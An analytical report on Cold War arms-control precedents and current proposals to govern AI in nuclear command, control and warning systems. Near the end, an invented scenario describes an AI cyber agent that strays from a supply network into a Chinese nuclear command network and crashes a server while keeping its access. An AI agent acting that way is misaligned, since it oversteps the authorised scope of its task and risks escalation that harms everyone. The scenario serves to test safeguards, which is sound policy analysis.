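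The multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) lets one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. President Johnson authorised the American programme in January 1965, partly so that the United States could overwhelm Soviet missile defences. Two years later, State Department officials proposed a ban on testing new weapons, which would have covered MIRVs. The military objected, and the first American flight test took place in August 1968.

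Each side could observe the other's test flights with satellites and radars. But once a missile had passed its tests, nobody could tell from outside how many warheads it carried, and the Soviet Union would not accept inspectors. A ban on test flights would therefore work only if both sides stopped before either had a reliable weapon.

The United States had flown seven tests on its Minuteman missiles by June 1969 and scheduled 21 more for the following year. In March 1970, the State Department memo *Preferred Limitations in SALT* (Spiers, 1970) recommended keeping a ban open as an option in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). It conceded that the United States could already stop testing and deploy the weapon with confidence. The Soviet Union could not, so it might refuse a ban that kept it from catching up.

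American officials could see what would happen without a ban. In 1969, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency predicted that the largest Soviet missiles could each carry eight warheads by 1978. An official calculated that 400 of these missiles could send 3,200 warheads at American silos. Spiers estimated up to 3,300 by the end of the decade.

President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger wanted to keep the American lead anyway. But Congress was pressing for restraint, and the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution to suspend deployments of strategic weapons. In April 1970, the United States offered to ban the testing and deployment of MIRVs but not their production, and insisted on inspections. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but not testing, without inspections. Each offer protected the side that made it, since the Americans could have kept building a weapon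 they had already tested and the Soviets could have finished developing theirs.

Kieninger concludes from the declassified files that Kissinger designed the American offer to fail. The arms control analyst Michael Krepon adds, in Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), that its conditions included dismantling Soviet early-warning radars.

The first SALT agreement, signed in May 1972, capped missile launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its ICBM force. The U.S. Department of Defense's official history of the period, *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, describes the new Soviet missiles as an emerging threat to the American silos. Kissinger told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about "the implications of a MIRVed world".

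Positions hardened much as advocates of early talks would predict, but we can't be sure that earlier talks would have prevented the problem. Nixon forbade his negotiators to propose a full freeze, so nobody knows whether Soviet leaders would have accepted one. They had avoided talks on strategic arms in 1967, when they were still behind. Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, argues that early limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted states that expect to lose their lead soon. Nixon's officials told him that the United States would soon lose its lead, but he still preferred keeping it for the time being to accepting early limits.

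Talking earlier does not solve this problem if one side is already ahead. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them concludes that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The best time to agree on a limit may be before either side knows who will gain most from the technology. That uncertainty could still exist for AI in nuclear warning, where the public record does not show who leads, but it probably no longer exists for military AI in general.

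### A channel before the crisis

The hotline between Washington and Moscow is the standard example of a channel that governments should have built sooner. It was well known by the early 1960s that a misunderstanding could lead to nuclear war within hours, yet messages between the two leaders took hours to send and translate. In April 1962, the United States proposed "rapid and reliable communications" between heads of government, and the Soviet Union made a similar proposal that July, according to *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, a State Department history. But the Soviet proposal was part of a programme for general disarmament, and Soviet negotiators would not separate the two.

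The Cuban missile crisis followed in October. In December, the United States suggested a list of measures that the two sides could adopt together or one at a time, and they signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963. The United States had a large lead in nuclear weapons, but this mattered little because a teletype line gave neither side a military advantage. American leaders used the line during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war to explain the movements of their fleet in the Mediterranean, and again during the 1973 war.

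The early proposals did not produce a hotline in time for the crisis, but they probably sped up the agreement afterwards, since both governments had already accepted the idea and needed only eight months to settle the details. Early talks can help in this modest way even when they appear to fail.

The hotline also partly answers a common doubt about applying Cold War examples to China. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points out that the United States and the Soviet Union reached their agreements while relations were improving and their arsenals were roughly equal, and that neither is true of the United States and China. This is a good reason to doubt that Washington and Beijing will soon agree to limit weapons. But it is a weaker objection to communication links, because the United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline only months after their worst crisis and years before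 their arsenals were roughly equal.

A channel is useful only if both sides answer. China cut off direct military dialogue with the United States in 2022, according to The Watch, a US military magazine. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) therefore call for regular talks as well as an incident line. The United States and China announced such a line for AI incidents in September 2026. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) classes it as a confidence-building measure because it would not restrict either side's use of AI.

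A 1971 agreement went further than the hotline by specifying when a government has to call. During the SALT talks, American and Soviet negotiators found that both sides worried about accidental war, with good reason, since American bombers carrying nuclear weapons had crashed in 1966 and 1968. The delegations set up a working group on the problem. The agreement didn't require either side to give up weapons or an advantage, and the group had settled the main issues by the summer of 1971, while any limit on MIRVs remained out of reach.

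The *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, published by the U.S. Department of State, requires each side to tell the other at once about an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Each side must also notify the other at once if its warning system detects unidentified objects, or if there are signs of interference with that system or its communications, when either event could lead to nuclear war. Each must announce in advance any missile launch that will cross its borders in the other's direction. The agreement has no end date.

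Lawfare, an online magazine on law and national security, proposes the 1963 and 1971 agreements as models for AI. The 1971 text is especially suitable because it refers to what a system does and doesn't mention how it works. If a neural network in a warning centre detected something it could not identify, the duty to notify would be the same as if a computer from 1971 had detected it.

But AI also exposes a weakness in this wording. If a model misclassified a satellite launch as a missile attack with high confidence, its operators would believe they had identified the object, and the duty to report an unidentified one might not apply. A modern version could require a government to ask about any apparent attack that only one source had detected. The 1971 agreement has only two parties, so a new one would also have to include China.

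### How long does a shared vocabulary take?

NC3 means different things in China and the United States, which shows why terminology matters. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), lists "terminology clarification" among the subjects of recent discussions between Chinese and American experts.

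It is harder to show that such work takes years. Johnson proposed the SALT talks in January 1967 and the two sides signed the first agreement in May 1972, but much of that delay had other causes. Soviet leaders wanted to catch up first, the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 stopped the talks from opening, and Nixon took most of 1969 to settle his position.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 is a better test. In the late 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft repeatedly passed dangerously close, and some ships bumped. The US Navy was stronger, but the Soviet Navy was growing from a coastal force into a worldwide one, so both had crews at risk. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Serious collisions occurred in April 1970 and October 1971.

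Once the talks began, two sessions of nine days each were enough to reach agreement. An encyclopaedia entry, *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, credits the naval staffs, who kept the discussion practical and away from political attention. The officers also shared a common language, because sailors of all nations already followed international rules for avoiding collisions. Specialists in nuclear warning have no such rules for AI, so they would have to agree on what counts as a test, an error or a human decision before they could write anything as precise. This makes the argument about vocabulary plausible, though there is little direct evidence for it.

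The agreement did not end dangerous encounters. A book reviewed in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea* lists more than 300 reportable incidents between the US Navy and the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972. The reviewer still thinks the agreement reduced tensions.

In one respect, this success counts against the case for early talks, because the two navies had sailed these ships for years before they agreed on how to behave. Rules on conduct do not require a government to give up equipment it has paid for, so starting talks late does less harm to such rules than to a ban.

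However, the navies could survive collisions and learn from them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) notes that governments negotiated the treaties on chemical and nuclear weapons after seeing the weapons used, and conjectures that highly advanced AI may not leave time for such lessons. The same worry applies more directly to nuclear warning systems, where the first serious mistake could start a nuclear war.

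Near misses in a warning centre are also much harder to learn from than collisions at sea, because only one government may know about a false alarm. The public did not hear of Petrov's until the 1990s. If each side sees only its own mistakes, officials have a reason to start discussing them before an accident makes the danger obvious.

### Should one set of talks cover everything?

Suppose an autonomous Chinese inspection satellite drifts towards an American satellite that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. American tracking software flags the approach as hostile. An AI-written intelligence summary then mentions it alongside reports of missile movements, and a commander begins to suspect an attack. No single group of negotiators or specialists would have the whole sequence on its agenda. Space diplomats would discuss the satellite's approach, specialists in military AI the tracking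 software, and nuclear negotiators the warning system.

Negotiators in the SALT talks had a similar problem with missile defences and MIRVs. Soviet defences around Moscow gave the United States a reason to put more warheads on each missile, and more warheads gave both sides a reason to build more defences. Spiers argued that a ban on MIRVs might not serve American interests without tight limits on defences. Negotiators who discussed only MIRVs or only defences would have missed how each affected the other.

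But covering both subjects did not guarantee a good result. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 severely limited missile defences, which removed the main public justification for MIRVs. The United States kept deploying MIRVs anyway. Officials had understood the connection for years, so they would not have learned anything new from a broader agenda.

Combining subjects can also hold up an agreement that is ready. In 1962 the Soviet Union insisted on treating a communications link as part of general disarmament, and the hotline came only after negotiators separated the two. Nixon tried to make progress in SALT depend on Soviet help in Vietnam, although Moscow had limited influence over the North Vietnamese. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, warns against the same mistake and wants to keep AI safety talks out of the economic contest between the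 United States and China.

The SALT delegations found a sensible middle way by negotiating the accidents agreement in a working group that belonged to the larger negotiation but could finish on its own. Governments could similarly have nuclear, space and AI specialists study the same crisis scenarios together, while letting each group sign what it can. This would address most of the concern about gaps without letting one dispute block everything.

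### Is it too early to write rules?

The most common objection to early talks is that nobody can define a technology that is still changing. Lamberth and Scharre, who favour some limits, concede that a "No AI" rule would be much less clear than a ban on poison gas, because people disagree about what counts as AI. They compare such a rule to nineteenth-century governments trying to ban industrialisation. Alert thresholds in existing warning systems would cause immediate argument.

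Past negotiators often chose the wrong details. Before the First World War, European governments banned poison gas released from projectiles. Germany kept within the wording in 1915 by releasing chlorine from canisters. Other rules required a submarine to surface and take a merchant ship's crew aboard before sinking the ship. Germany tried at first to comply, but surfaced submarines were vulnerable even to lightly armed merchant ships. A rule on AI could likewise fail by naming a method that engineers soon replace or by demanding behaviour that no military can keep up in war.

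These failures are a good reason to write rules about functions and conduct. The blinding-laser protocol depends on a weapon's purpose, and the 1971 agreement depends on what a warning system detects. *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (Kühn and Williams, 2024) likewise proposes focusing on actions that could lead to escalation instead of on capabilities. A rule that a human must confirm an attack using two independent sources would not need a definition of AI.

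That answer works better for dialogue and promises than for limits that the parties want to check. A navy can see a ship turn towards it, but Lamberth and Scharre point out that an adversary probably could not observe how a state uses AI in nuclear command. A government that says clearly what it will do may therefore have no way to prove that it does so.

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) object to the whole comparison with weapons. They argue that negotiators can count missiles but cannot usefully count or cap a general-purpose technology. They also expect China to cheat, and think limits would help it catch up because it is behind in important areas. The first point is a serious objection to caps on AI as a whole, but it has much less force against a narrow promise about who may order a nuclear launch, which would leave AI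 research and the economy alone. Their fear of helping a rival catch up closely resembles Nixon's view of MIRVs, in which the American lead lasted only a few years.

Even a well-defined rule might soon be out of date. Lawfare warns that measures on AI need to be flexible because models improve so quickly. In a November 2026 paper introducing a project on AI and nuclear risk, Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, countered that how fast militaries absorb AI matters more than how fast the technology improves. A military gains little from a new capability until it has changed its training, doctrine and routines. These changes are slow, so the centre expects an agreement reached now to cover capabilities that "remain in flux for years rather than months".

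Nuclear forces have often been slow to adopt new technology. The United States took about five years to go from authorising MIRVs to deploying them, and its nuclear command system used eight-inch floppy disks until 2019. Officials who require two independent sources of warning are unlikely to replace their software every time a company releases a better AI model.

Evidence from conventional war points the other way, since commanders have already used Maven in a real campaign. Adoption can also start slowly and then speed up. An armed force might take years to approve a platform and connect it to its data, then replace the model inside it within days. An agreement on launch authority or on confirming attacks could therefore last much longer than one on the tools analysts use to summarise intelligence.

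Slow adoption complicates the case for early talks in two ways. First, if militaries need years to absorb AI, governments can also wait longer before they act. But ministries commit money and sign contracts long before a system enters service, so the useful time for talks may end well before deployment. Second, negotiators who act while a capability is still changing do not yet know how armies will use it. The rule on gas failed about sixteen years after governments adopted it because of its wording, not because chemistry had moved too fast.

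Perry World House is probably right about the core of nuclear command, and its argument is a good reason not to dismiss an agreement just because AI changes quickly. But the pace of adoption matters less than how negotiators write the rule. A rule about a function could survive rapid change, while a rule about a particular technique could fail even if militaries adopted nothing new for a decade.

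### Could talks make things worse?

Some critics worry that talks would legitimise AI in nuclear command. A government that discusses the responsible use of AI in warning systems has largely accepted that militaries will put it there. Lamberth and Scharre warn more generally of "ethics-washing", in which institutions publish good principles about AI without changing what they do.

Some AI is already in nuclear and space security systems, and militaries are adding more without an agreement, so refusing to talk would not keep it out. But a narrow agreement could give false comfort. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator in SALT, warned in 1969 that leaving some weapons out of a deal would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The agreement he later helped negotiate capped missiles, and both sides then competed in warheads. A ban on machines that launch nuclear weapons could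 have a similar effect if governments treated it as permission for all other uses of AI, including software used to warn a president that an attack is under way.

Governments can also use talks as propaganda. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that the American proposal on MIRVs would give the administration a "positive public posture". The White House knew that Moscow would refuse the inspections it called for, but the proposal did help to deflect pressure from Congress. The United States and China now suspect each other of something similar over AI. Dodge and Hochberg call multilateral governance frameworks "an attack vector" for China. Thorbecke reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has warned that safety talks could become another American attempt to contain China.

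Outsiders cannot always tell a sincere offer from one that the side making it expects to fail. On paper, the American proposal of 1970 would have stopped a deployment that was about to begin. The intention behind its conditions is clear mainly because historians can now read the files. Specialists who negotiate in private have less reason to posture, which seems to have helped the naval officers in 1971 and 1972. But if private talks fail, the public may not learn for decades which side refused, or why.

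## What exactly has been proposed?

Think tanks, academics and campaign groups have written most of the specific proposals on AI in nuclear systems. The proposed measures range from having governments explain what they mean by certain terms to binding them to a treaty. Many proposals combine light and heavy measures, so two that both call for "human control" may require very different things. They also differ in how many governments would have to agree, from two to all nine nuclear states.

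### Where the proposals come from

The US State Department paid for two of the earlier texts. In February 2023, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published confidence-building measures in *AI–NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*. Su and colleagues cite it for the idea of renouncing or limiting AI in certain weapon systems, and for its advice to train policymakers and diplomats in AI.

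The European Leadership Network, a think tank that draws on past and present European leaders, ran the other project. It commissioned studies of the debates in China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom, then brought together experts from all of the P5. In two exercises, the experts explored how a crisis might escalate if a state believed its adversary had put AI into its NC3. Saltini (2023) drew on these confidential discussions in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* to argue for a moratorium on high-risk AI models.

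A third dialogue, the Normandy P5 Initiative, ran from January 2022 to December 2024. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy and the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, held four roundtables and consulted the disarmament ambassadors of the five countries. Military officials, political leaders and academics attended the last roundtable, which puts it closer to track 1.5 than to track 2. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group, appeared two months later. It represents only the views of those two organisations, so the officials' presence at the roundtables does not show that their governments accept it.

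Brookings, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's CISS have held a track 2 dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, set out an American and a Chinese view in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026). AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) notes that the dialogue helps inform official discussions, but that neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

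In October 2025, Su and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published a paper funded by the German foreign ministry. It lists the most options and is the least committed to any one of them.

In the most public of these efforts, more than 200 people met at the Pope's summer residence near Rome in July 2026. They included Nobel laureates, religious leaders, nuclear experts and AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). Their statement, *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026), is better known as the Rome Declaration.

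Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, spoke at the assembly and published his own list of measures that September. The association's magazine ran two features in November. One of them, *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), argues that cooperative security agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The other is about reducing the risks of AI in nuclear operations.

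| Author | Parties | Functions covered | Legal form | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Security and Technology, 2023 | Nuclear-armed rivals | Certain weapon systems; training of officials | Confidence-building measures | None in the account by Su and colleagues |
| Saltini, 2023 | All nine nuclear states, starting with the P5 | Neural networks and other high-risk models in NC3 | Moratorium | To be worked out during the pause |
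| Future of Life Institute and Strategic Foresight Group, 2025 | P5 first, other nuclear states later | Early warning, decision support, launch command, attacks on NC3 | Political declaration, mutual promises, voluntary national measures | National audits, technical meetings, perhaps an agency later |
| Su and colleagues, 2025 | Nuclear states, in some cases with others | NC3, AI in conventional forces, autonomous nuclear weapons | Mostly voluntary, with one possible ban | Mainly national regulators and national declarations |
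| Sisson and Jiang for Brookings, 2026 | United States and China | Launch decisions, AI-enabled cyberattacks on NC3 and vital infrastructure | Mutual red lines and a hotline | None in the account by AsiaOne |
| Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026 | Not specified | NC3 and launch systems | Treaty | National fail-safe reviews only |
| Arms Control Association, September and November 2026 | Major nuclear-armed states | Launch decisions, command systems, AI tools in nuclear operations | Coordinated pledges, ideally a binding agreement | Regular reports by militaries, independent audits |

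The last column contains little detail. Only Kimball asks for independent audits, and he does not say who would have the clearance to carry them out.

### Exchanging definitions and promising human control

The American and Chinese teams in the Brookings dialogue each wrote a glossary of AI terms so that either side could look up what the other meant. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* is the American half. Parallel glossaries are a clever way to start because neither side has to accept the other's definitions, but they leave the disagreement in place. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025), an opinion piece, points out that the two teams had not finalised a common glossary by October 2025. Chinese experts had begun to define "meaningful human control", a term their American counterparts did not use.

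In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang argues that researchers need to study real military uses of AI before anyone can define meaningful human control in practice, so more discussion of vocabulary may not settle the question. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao supports Sisson's suggestion that the two sides start instead by ranking the risks of military AI. They could agree that one use is more dangerous than another without agreeing on where human control ends.

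The Future of Life Institute framework proposes that the P5 add AI to the nuclear glossary their experts have already written, and publish nuclear doctrines that explain how they will use AI. Publishing a doctrine is a much bigger step than defining a word, because a government needs a policy first. According to the framework, one obstacle to an agreement is a lack of clarity within each of the five governments about how they might use AI in nuclear command. Asking for doctrines might therefore be most useful for the debate it prompts within each government.

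Declarations of human control go a little further than definitions, because they are promises that a government could break. The simplest version covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which Presidents Biden and Xi said in November 2024 should stay with humans. No leader is known to want a machine to make that decision, so the promise requires governments to give up very little. Jiang wants it accompanied by a shared definition, because otherwise both governments could use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

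In the framework's broader version, the leaders of the P5 would commit to human responsibility over nuclear decision-making, "including the decision support and communication systems". This would follow their January 2022 joint statement on avoiding nuclear war. They could issue the commitment first and tell officials to work out the details, or let officials build up to it in the P5 process. Including decision support addresses the most important gap in existing statements, but "responsibility" is a weak word for the purpose, because a president is already responsible for a decision based on a bad computer analysis.

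The framework's other provisions make the promise more concrete. States would use AI only to support human judgement, and they would have to compare any warning from a probabilistic model with another source. An official could check whether a warning centre makes these comparisons, but could not check compliance with the declaration itself in the same way.

Su and colleagues suggest reviving a sentence on human control that the United States left out of its 2023 declaration on military AI when seeking other countries' support. Officials from some non-nuclear states had objected privately that it might legitimise human decisions to use nuclear weapons. A statement that reassures one nuclear power about another may look to everyone else like an endorsement of nuclear weapons.

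### Reporting incidents and avoiding them

Jiang proposes a US-Chinese military hotline because one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious cyber activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate. A government could use the hotline to explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The official US-Chinese channel for AI incidents, announced later in September 2026, resembles Jiang's idea, though that does not prove his paper influenced it. Lonergan points out that the official channel has no mechanism for enforcement or verification.

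Other proposals differ on who a hotline should connect and when it should be used. The framework would connect the P5 and let them call about a malfunction of AI in NC3 "or in case of any doubt". This wording is better because a government that sees something strange will rarely know at first whether AI caused it. Su and colleagues would adapt existing crisis lines or add new ones between pairs of rivals. They think a line could be especially useful for India and Pakistan, whose brief war in May 2025 came with many AI-generated fakes. A government could use the line to disown a fabricated video of its leader.

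Carla Freeman, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that hotlines with China work. According to AsiaOne, she argues that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023 because nobody in the system wants to talk until the top leadership has settled on a response. That "may take days if not longer", while an AI incident might leave only minutes to respond. This is a strong objection to a hotline that only connects two offices. A better hotline would give duty officers standing permission to send a short message, for instance that their side is investigating and has not ordered an attack.

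Su and colleagues also want rules to prevent some incidents, and their models are the Incidents at Sea agreement and a 1989 US-Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities. The rules could set out how navies should behave when they operate uncrewed vessels near each other's ballistic missile submarines. They could build on a voluntary 2014 naval code that China, France, Russia and the United States already accept.

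That would work for an underwater drone that follows a submarine too closely. It would be harder to apply to another of Su and colleagues' examples, an Australian, British and American trial of AI that processes sonar data to track Chinese submarines. A crew can see or hear a vessel that comes too close, but cannot tell how a computer on shore is analysing a recording.

### Testing standards and firebreaks

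The framework calls for international protocols for testing AI in NC3, with agreed standards of performance. These would be the first measures to affect how engineers build a system. Su and colleagues expect most of this work to happen inside each country, because the systems are secret. They suggest borrowing from the European Union's AI Act, which sets stricter requirements for riskier uses.

Compliance with a numerical standard would be very difficult to prove. Suppose the parties agreed that a warning system may give a false alarm on no more than one day in 10,000. If the true rate were exactly that, the chance of going n days without a false alarm would be 0.9999ⁿ, which falls to 5% after about 30,000 days. A state would therefore need about 82 years without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that its system met the standard. Engineers could replay old sensor data or run simulations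 instead, but the result would then depend on how realistic those tests were.

A standard for procedures would be more practical. It could require engineers to try to fool every model with deceptive data, or to run a second algorithm trained on different data, which the framework lists among its national measures. Two governments could compare such procedures without revealing how well their systems performed.

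The Rome Declaration and Su and colleagues both favour fail-safe reviews, in which a government searches its own nuclear forces for ways that an error or an intruder could cause a launch. Su and colleagues note that the United States conducted one in 2022, and want any future review to cover technical failures of AI. States can do this without negotiating or trusting anyone, but a review won't make a rival more confident unless the rival learns something about the result. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a summary of an expert roundtable held with the Future of Life Institute, finds "significant space for policy intervention" to reduce the risks from AI in NC3.

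In an editorial for the Arms Control Association, Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would stop AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear use. He does not say how they would be built, but two of the other texts describe devices that could do this.

The framework would use an air gap, a physical separation between computer networks, to cut the launch command off from the early-warning and decision-support systems. Software could still warn a president of incoming missiles, but nothing it produced could pass over the network and become an order. Su and colleagues suggest a shutdown mechanism, by analogy with what AI companies promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul for models whose risks become intolerable.

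Either device would help prevent an unauthorised launch but could also interfere with an authorised one. An enemy who learned how to trigger an automatic shutdown could use it to disable a nuclear command system just before an attack. Military planners who require that orders always get through would be right to worry about that. An air gap is safer because it has no trigger, though people would need time to carry information across it. The framework acknowledges that leaders could still misjudge the situation if they had very little time between the warning and the decision.

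### A pause on neural networks

A moratorium would require states to hold back a technology that some of them want. Saltini makes the case for one in a short commentary, also from 2023, using an imagined war over Taiwan in 2029. An American warning system built on deep learning has detected every test launch for four years. It then reports a barrage of Chinese submarine-launched missiles. The operator has no time to check the report, and the United States retaliates for an attack that never happened. Nobody can establish why the model made the mistake, though a submarine drill and unusual weather may have contributed.

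The commentary proposes that all nine nuclear states keep neural networks out of critical NC3 systems, with the P5 beginning the discussions. Saltini's longer report makes a narrower proposal. Models would be scored by risk, and the moratorium would apply only to the dangerous ones, mainly large language models. For less dangerous models, officials would discuss human control while non-officials worked on technical ways to ensure it. A small neural network that sorts infrared images might be banned under the commentary's proposal but not under the report's.

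It is also unclear when the pause would end. The commentary first asks for a moratorium until the technology is "fully explainable", a condition that neural networks may never meet. Later it would accept ending the pause once there are robust criteria for using them, or once people can understand and rely on them substantially better. This matters to a government deciding whether to join, because the first condition could turn a temporary delay into something close to a permanent ban.

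Saltini's precedent for a pause is the 1992 American moratorium on nuclear tests, which gave scientists time to develop alternatives and made it easier for the United States to support a test ban treaty. The precedent is encouraging, but the United States had already conducted more than 1,000 tests, so it gave up unusually little by stopping. No state has comparable experience with neural networks in nuclear warning. A pause could also favour countries that have already installed them. If it applied only to new integration, for example, NORAD could keep Pathfinder while other countries could not add an equivalent.

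Robin Geiss, who heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, has suggested a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds that scientists would define, according to the South China Morning Post. He would like the United States and China to take it up. Because the thresholds would not name a technique, they would go out of date less quickly than a ban on neural networks, but somebody would have to measure each military system to know whether it had crossed one.

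### What would a treaty forbid?

The narrowest proposed ban would prohibit autonomous nuclear weapon systems, such as drones or uncrewed underwater vehicles that carry a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues describe it as a concrete and easily achievable near-term goal. They would extend it to any autonomous platform able to carry nuclear weapons, so that a state could not evade the ban by calling its drone conventional.

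Calling the ban "easily achievable" is too optimistic. Su and colleagues themselves mention reports that Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed autonomous torpedo. Extending the ban to dual-capable platforms would also affect large drones that several armed forces want for conventional war. The ban would be clear, and it would come before such weapons are thought to be in service, but it would not cover warning or decision support.

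The Rome Declaration goes much further and calls for a treaty "prohibiting the reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. The treaty's scope would depend on the word "reckless", which the declaration does not define. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), the text of Kimball's speech at the assembly, quotes the head of US Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to its mission. The United States would have to remove these tools under a ban on all integration, but any government could sign a ban on "reckless" integration and describe its own use as careful.

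Negotiators could make the wording more precise by listing forbidden acts, such as treating a single model's output as confirmation of an attack. The laureates may have chosen a vague word deliberately, since more than 200 people had to accept it. Their declaration does contain one precise rule, that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. But that rule repeats the least demanding of the promises in a legal form that is harder to agree on.

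Kimball's preferred agreement is close to this. The major nuclear states would commit to effective human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and ideally the commitment would be legally binding. The regular reports on AI tools that he proposes would add more than making the commitment binding, because officials would have to describe the tools they use even if no court could enforce the agreement.

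Both texts also contain measures that do not mention AI. The Rome Declaration calls for states to lower alert levels, allow more time for decisions and move away from launch on warning. Kimball wants them to abandon postures that require prompt retaliation. These are probably the most effective proposals in either text against a false alarm, whatever software produced it. They are also among the hardest to get adopted, because they would change nuclear strategy and not just the tools used to carry it out.

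Even sympathetic experts doubt that a general treaty is near. Geiss concedes that a global convention on military AI is unrealistic in the current climate. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, whom Clarke quotes, calls the Rome Declaration a useful starting point but says its practical value will depend on what governments do next.

### If an AI system broke into a nuclear command network

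Sisson and Jiang worry that an AI system could interfere with a nuclear command network, leaving the affected country minutes to judge whether its rival has attacked. An invented example shows what their proposals would change and how the Future of Life Institute framework differs.

Suppose an American cyber unit, in a crisis over Taiwan, tells an AI agent to map a Chinese army supply network. The agent finds a password that also works on a connected network, which shows headquarters the condition of China's mobile missiles and carries orders to their crews. While trying to keep its access, the agent crashes a server. Headquarters loses contact with several missile brigades, and Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to the United States. They cannot tell whether the intrusion is a malfunction, spying or the first step in an attack on China's nuclear forces. Chinese leaders might send more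 missiles out of their bases to protect them. American satellites would detect the movement, and American officers might conclude China was preparing to fire.

Under Sisson's rule, only humans may initiate an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3. To follow it, the American unit would have to build its agent to stop and ask a human before entering such a network. This could prevent the incident if the agent recognised where it was. But it might not, because it began in a supply network and China is unlikely to publish a map of its nuclear communications.

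The rule would also leave a human free to order the same attack. If Chinese officials trusted the United States to obey the rule, they might take the intrusion as proof that a person had approved it. They would need to hear otherwise quickly, so Jiang's hotline would be essential, though it would help only if someone in Beijing answered. An American officer could explain that nobody had authorised the intrusion and that the unit had shut the agent down. A government that had started a deliberate attack might say the same, so the Americans would be more convincing if they also helped Chinese engineers find the agent and restart the server.

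Under the framework, the United States would have promised not to carry out cyberattacks on NC3, even with human approval. It would also have promised not to use AI with the intent to harm, disrupt or gain unauthorised access to another party's nuclear capabilities. That prohibition is stronger than Sisson's, but it is weak here because it depends on intent, and the Americans never meant to enter the network. The promise would mainly make commanders more careful about where they sent their agents.

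The framework's engineering measures would have made more difference. A Chinese audit might have found the shared password. If China had separated its launch command from the systems that inform its leaders, the agent could not have reached the channel that carries orders. Headquarters would have been unable to monitor the missiles but could still have spoken to the crews, so China's leaders would have had less reason to hurry. China could also have used the crisis channel to ask what was happening without first accusing the United States of an attack. Because the framework includes all of the P5, China could also have asked Russia, France and the United Kingdom, in case one of them had disguised its own intrusion as American.

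The Brookings proposals would mostly restrain the intruder and help it explain a mistake, while the framework would also limit the damage to the victim. China could carry out the audit and the separation by itself at any time, but it would need an agreement for the hotline and for any promise that others will stay out of its networks.

The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities suggests a way around the problem of intent. It covers interference with command and control networks that could harm the other side's personnel or equipment. If one side reports such interference and the other finds that its own forces are causing it, those forces must act quickly to stop it, whether or not they meant to cause it. A similar duty between the United States and China would fit an accident by an AI agent better than either of the newer texts.

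### Do any of the proposals cover satellites?

The proposals address space only in passing. The Rome Declaration does not mention it, and neither does Kimball's September list or AsiaOne's account of the Brookings proposals. The framework mentions satellites as a source of data and a target for enemy interference, and calls for each state to protect its signals against jamming and spoofing. Su and colleagues cite a Chinese radar satellite, believed to carry AI processors, that took images of an American naval base in Norfolk, Virginia. They list this among the provocative activities for which states could agree on procedures, but do not say what the procedures for satellites would be.

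Some of the measures would still affect satellites. A moratorium on neural networks in NC3 would apply to software that interprets infrared images from warning satellites. A promise not to attack NC3 would protect its satellites, at least if both sides count them as part of NC3. China and the United States use the term differently.

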